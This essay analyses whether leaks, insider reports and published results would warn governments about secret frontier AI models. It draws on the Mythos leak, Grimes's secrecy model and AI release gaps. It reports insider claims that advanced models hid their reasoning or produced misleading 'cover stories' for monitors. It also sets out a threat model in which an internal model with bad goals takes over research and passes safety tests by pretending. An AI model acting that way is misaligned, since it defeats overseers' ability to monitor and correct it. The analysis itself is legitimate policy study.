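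Leaks could show outsiders what is coming, and they could help a rival catch up, which would postpone or prevent a decisive advantage. But a given leak may do only one of these.

### Existence, abilities, method and weights

A leak may reveal only that a model exists. A government that learned the model's measured abilities, such as its results on the 32-step network test, would know how worried to be. Knowing the model's design and how the lab trained it would help a rival build something similar. Anyone who obtained its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it once they had enough chips.

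A government that wants warning most needs measurements of what a lab's models can do, while a rival that wants to catch up would rather have the method or the weights. Anyone who steals the weights has good reason to keep quiet, so a theft could end a lab's lead without warning anyone else.

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes two breaches. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned something about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Both breaches suggest that labs leak, but the public probably learned little from either about what the best models could do.

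### The Mythos files

In March 2026 the public did learn about a model's abilities from a leak, at least in outline. A default setting in Anthropic's content management system made uploaded files public, which exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The magazine *Fortune* broke the story. The files included two drafts of a blog post about a new model, identical except for the model's name, which was "Mythos" in one and "Capybara" in the other.

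In the drafts, Anthropic claimed the model got "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. It also said the model was far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities and warned that attackers with such models could outpace defenders. Anthropic then confirmed to *Fortune* that it was testing a new model it considered a "step change".

Anthropic began using the first version of the model internally on 24 February, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026. News of it had leaked by 27 March, and Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. The leak therefore gave the public at least eleven days of extra notice, which is not much for a government that needs 18 months.

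Epoch AI's analysis later confirmed the drafts' claim that the model was unusually good at hacking. But that analysis did not appear until June, and the passages that The Decoder quotes contain no figures, so in March outsiders had no way to check what the company said about its own model.

The leak is also weaker evidence for the third premise than it seems, because Anthropic had written the drafts for possible publication and was already testing the model with selected customers. An organisation can be careless with draft announcements and still protect information it plans to keep secret.

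### What insiders told Axios

A better test is whether people reveal things their employers would rather keep quiet. On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Many employees no longer believed the companies could do so. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

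Researchers have monitored models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out before answering. The sources also said that in internal tests, the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or produced a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

In the replies Mills reports, neither company disputes that stronger models exist. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security.

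A lab probably couldn't hide a large advance from everyone outside if this many people will discuss its most sensitive arguments with a reporter. But the report gives no test scores. At the recent pace, "far more powerful" could mean two months of progress, or about 2 points on the ECI, or it could mean a year, or about 14 points. People worried about a model are also more likely to call a journalist, so the sources may not represent their colleagues.

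### How long a secret can last

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a simple model of how long groups can keep secrets. He wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. The chance that a secret has come out after *t* years is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Here N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is each person's chance of exposing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident.

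Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. One was PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Grimes assumed that 30,000 people had known about it for six years and that the chance of exposure had reached 50% by then, which gives a p of about 4 in a million. A scandal over unreliable forensic tests at the FBI gives a value 60 times as high. The table applies both values to a secret that 5,000 people know.

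| Chance that each person exposes it in a year | Out within 6 months | Out within 5 years | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.09 in a million (PRISM) | 1% | 10% | 34 years |
| 245 in a million (FBI forensics) | 30% | 97% | 1 year |

At the lower value, 5,000 people would probably keep the secret for decades. Grimes's conclusion that large conspiracies are soon exposed relies on much larger groups, such as the 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak.

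However, the lower value is an unrealistically low estimate of how often people leak. Grimes chose it to be as generous as possible to the conspirators, and it assumes that the NSA's entire staff of 30,000 knew about PRISM. If only 1,000 of them had known, p would be 30 times as high, and 5,000 people would reach even odds of exposure in about 18 months.

The formula also has a flaw that matters for short secrets. Grimes calls φ the expected number of leaks per year, but his expression for it is the chance of at least one leak in a year, which can't exceed 1. As a result, the formula never gives a 50% chance of exposure in less than about eight months, no matter how many people know the secret or how freely they talk. Replacing φ with N × p removes this limit. The change hardly affects the first row, but in the second row the chance of exposure reaches 50% after about 7 months instead of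 12.

A few weeks after publication, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, acknowledged a separate error. The original equation works only if the number of people stays constant, which is rarely true of an AI lab. The general version, which he used again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, adds up the risk over time as the number changes. When each person's risk is tiny, this is roughly the same as counting person-years. At the PRISM value, it takes about 170,000 person-years to reach a 50% chance of exposure.

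The philosopher Kurtis Hagen raises a more basic objection in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). Nobody can count the secrets people have kept, so a sample of exposed ones is weak evidence of how often secrets come out. Grimes recognised this bias but thought his generous assumptions outweighed it. Hagen adds, following the philosopher David Coady, that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. A cover-up of a faked moon landing would have to last forever, whereas an AI lab might need to hide a model only until it had a decisive advantage.

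### Why labs leak more, and how they could leak less

AI labs probably leak far more often than Grimes's model suggests. An employee who tells a friend about a new AI model risks being fired rather than imprisoned, and can often find another job nearby. Labs also need to impress customers, investors and recruits, so they keep hinting at what they have.

If OpenAI and Anthropic employ 10,000 people between them and two dozen of those people spoke to Mills for the Axios report, that is about one in 400 for a single article, or roughly 600 times the PRISM value for a whole year. This rough comparison exaggerates the difference, because some of her sources may work elsewhere and describing a debate reveals less than exposing a whole programme.

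A lab could become much more secretive by telling fewer people. Suppose each person who knows about a model has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year. If 1,000 people know, a leak becomes more likely than not after about 25 days. If only 50 know, that takes about 17 months, nearly as long as our example government needs for its whole response.

AI could make small teams more practical. As models do more of the research, a lab needs fewer people who understand its latest advance, so fewer people could reveal it while socializing with researchers from other labs. A lab could also divide the work so that each employee knows only a part. Hagen cites a former liaison between the US military and the CIA who described how this division kept any single leak from revealing much.

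AI Frontiers notes that completely isolated computer networks could slow development and put off talented people who are used to Silicon Valley's open culture. While several labs are close in capability, one that made its researchers miserable might lose them to a rival, along with what they know. A government project, or a lab that was already far ahead, could tolerate more secrecy.

### Secrets that reach only a rival

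The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, but most of them did not know what they were helping to build. If all of them had known for two years, even the PRISM value would give about a 50% chance of exposure. The American public first learned of the bomb when President Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima in August 1945.

Stalin's government had years of warning about the atomic bomb because several spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on it at Los Alamos, passed information to Soviet intelligence. American voters and most members of Congress had no warning.

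The third premise can be true for some outsiders and false for others. A great power with good spies might follow a secret AI project closely and would have no reason to tell the public or smaller countries what it found. AI Frontiers expects foreign governments to target unreleased models especially, because stealing a released one would leave them months behind. If they succeeded, two governments might know about a dangerous model while everyone else had seen only last year's products.

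### The case that the best models will stay inside

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, makes the most detailed argument that outsiders will see less of the strongest AI. It begins with the fact that every advanced model exists inside the company that built it before anyone else can use it, then gives two reasons for a company to keep the model there.

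A lab might keep a model that can do AI research to itself for two reasons. First, AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most expensive workers. The model might turn hundreds of them into the equivalent of tens of millions, and the revenue from selling access to it could look small by comparison. Second, selling access would also give the model to the lab's rivals, who could use it to catch up. If the first company to build AGI stands to win most of the market, a lab may prefer to reveal nothing until it has built it.

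Stix and colleagues also think that companies may test internal models less thoroughly than released ones and give them fewer safeguards. Developers might then find out what a model can do only when they use it. This weakens the leak premise, because employees cannot leak an ability that nobody in the company has noticed.

They admit that they found only limited evidence that companies are already keeping models internal for longer. One of their examples is Safe Superintelligence, which says its only product will be a safe superintelligence. If it keeps to that plan, the public may never use any of its earlier models.

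Revenue is a good reason to doubt that most labs will follow. OpenAI and Anthropic have paying customers who could switch to a competitor. Anthropic also raised a record $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), and its new shareholders will expect growth. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profit before safety. If executives do, labs will probably release models sooner.

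But the pressure to release a model is strongest when rivals are close. A lab that was pulling further ahead could keep its best model inside and still sell the best product on the market. Outsiders would most need to know what the lab had at that point. In the leaked drafts, Anthropic also described Mythos as very expensive to run, so selling it widely may have been less attractive than its abilities suggest.

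### How far behind the public is

The table gives what outsiders know about the release gaps of three models. Voice Engine is OpenAI's tool for imitating a person's voice.

| Model | Inside the company | Available to the public | Release gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about September 2022 | March 2023 | 6 months |
| Voice Engine | late 2022 | early 2024 | over a year |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | not by late June 2026 | at least 4 months |

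The figures for the two OpenAI models come from Stix and colleagues, and those for Mythos from *Beware delaying public deployment*. Three models are too few to show a trend, and the gap depends on who counts as an outsider. Anthropic's selected partners got Mythos Preview in April, only about six weeks after its first internal use.

OpenAI already had GPT-4 when ChatGPT surprised the public in November 2022. Stix and colleagues also cite an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022. A journalist reported this in 2023, when ChatGPT was already public. Both labs had models that would have surprised almost everyone, and the public did not learn of them in time for the news to matter.

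A fixed release gap hides more when progress is faster. If capability doubles at a steady rate, then

public level ÷ internal level = 2^(−release gap ÷ doubling time).

Suppose we measure capability by the length of the tasks AI can complete, and that this length doubles every 4 months. If public models lag internal ones by 6 months, they have 2^(−1.5), or about 35%, of the internal capability. When the best public model can do tasks that take a person 10 hours, the best internal one can do tasks that take about 28. If the doubling time fell to 2 months with the same gap, public models would have only 12.5% of the internal capability.

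If outsiders learn about abilities only from released models, they lose six months of warning in both cases, which is half of our example government's spare year. The government could allow for a constant delay by assuming that labs are always six months ahead of what it can test.

A growing delay is more misleading than a constant one. Suppose the delay between building a model and releasing it grows from 6 months to 12 over a year. The lab makes 12 months of progress in that year, but the public sees only 6 months' worth. Analysts who follow released models would think progress had slowed by half. If the lab later released its best model, they would see a sudden jump, even though progress inside the lab had been smooth.

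News of accidents can also arrive late. OpenAI took about three months, from June to September 2026, to disclose an incident involving Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. Google took about four months, from May to September, to disclose an incident of its own. If capability was doubling every four months, the labs' best models would have become about 1.7 times as capable during OpenAI's delay and about twice as capable during Google's.

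The public heard much sooner about an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the victim made it public. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

### Mathematics from models nobody else can use

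Labs sometimes advertise unreleased models by publishing their results. OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad came from a model it did not plan to release for months. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* lists later examples from 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In September it claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 significant results at once.

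On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. It has important consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge did not at first say which version of Claude he had used (International Business Times, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*). Mills later reported that it was an unreleased "research" version.

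Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets computers check each step of an argument. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the proof was correct. Volunteers had run the code through several independent checkers and confirmed that it proved the right statement. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis but not the more general version that Alpöge also claims to have proved.

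People will take longer to understand the proof. The mathematician James Maynard noted that nobody yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). As of early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution.

The proof is far better evidence about a hidden model than the Mythos drafts, because outsiders could check it within a day without trusting Anthropic or using the model. They also got it quickly. Alpöge messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a Sunday night about announcing the result and published it that Friday, according to Eisenstadt and Metz in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*.

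Hardly anyone had expected it, though. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another of the Clay Institute's prize problems would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

Anthropic had published a clue in August. According to AFP's *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the company announced then that a Claude model it had not released had made progress beyond an old result connected with the hypothesis. But the company did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If someone had leaked everything Anthropic believed about the problem that month, outsiders would have learned that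 the company thought a proof was unlikely to come that way.

People disagree about what the result means for other abilities. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of enriched uranium. Understanding AI takes this view seriously but says it could be totally wrong, because the skill needed for the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

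Labs also choose which results to publicize. Proving a famous theorem would impress investors and do little to alarm any military. A lab that had found a way to disable a rival's power grid would have much less reason to publish it, particularly if it was working for a government.

### Whether to keep the strongest models inside

According to Mills, people at both companies have discussed whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. This would appeal to people worried about misuse, because criminals could not use the models and defenders could get access first, as they did with Mythos. AI Frontiers calls the time before release an "adaptation buffer" in which society can prepare.

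*Beware delaying public deployment* argues against delay on the grounds that an AI used inside a lab could determine the goals of its successors. Suppose an internal model with bad goals takes over a lab's research and builds a much more capable model that shares them. By the time anyone considers releasing the successor, it may be able to pass the safety tests by pretending to have good goals, or to persuade people to release it. Checking models before release would then be too late, and the time to intervene would be before the lab let the first model do its research.

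A wide gap also leaves everyone else less time to understand what is happening. The essay therefore recommends against delaying public release unless a lab also slows development and internal use. It suggests that labs release models that can nearly automate AI research to the public before using them for their own research.

According to the essay, plausibly the biggest drawback of public models is that they help other companies speed up their own AI research. The essay also acknowledges that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that its conclusion is far from certain.

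A lab could also release a model only through limited products. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes proposals to offer advanced AI through business, scientific and mathematical applications without giving the public its full abilities. This would bring in revenue and reduce some kinds of misuse, but it would make it harder for outsiders to learn what the underlying model could do.

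Labs could give earlier warning by publishing the measured abilities of models they are not ready to release. Anthropic's index of AI-led research and OpenAI's log-perplexity figures are steps in this direction, but each company chooses what to publish and could stop. California's SB 53 does require a public risk report, but the deadline is the model's release. Published tests also cover only the abilities someone thought to measure. An advantage of full release is that many people using a model for their own purposes may discover abilities that the lab's testers missed.

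### Acting on a leak

A government can do little with a leak it doesn't believe. The Mythos story became credible quickly because Anthropic confirmed it. A lab with more to hide could refuse to comment or call the story exaggerated, and officials would have to decide whom to trust. Hagen observes that even confessions often fail to settle whether a conspiracy happened, partly because there are so many dubious confessions. Rumours about secret AI breakthroughs could have the same problem.

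Suppose a government thinks there is a 2% chance that a certain lab is close to a decisive capability. If the lab is close, there is a 50% chance that a newspaper will report it within the year. If it is not, there is still a 5% chance of a similar story, because employees exaggerate or misunderstand what they have seen. When the story appears, the chance that the lab really is close rises to

(0.02 × 0.5) ÷ (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 17%.

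A second, independent story of the same quality would raise it to about 67%. But reporters often talk to the same people, and a second story from the same sources would add very little.

At 17%, the government would have good reason to ask to test the model, since a false alarm would waste only a few weeks of work. It would have very little reason to sabotage the lab's data centres, an option that Hendrycks and colleagues expect some states to consider, because there would be an 83% chance that the alarm was false. A more specific leak would help it choose. If officials knew which ability the lab had measured, how well the model did and when the lab first used it, they could test the claim directly. The people who spoke to Axios gave the public a reason to ask for these details but did not provide them.
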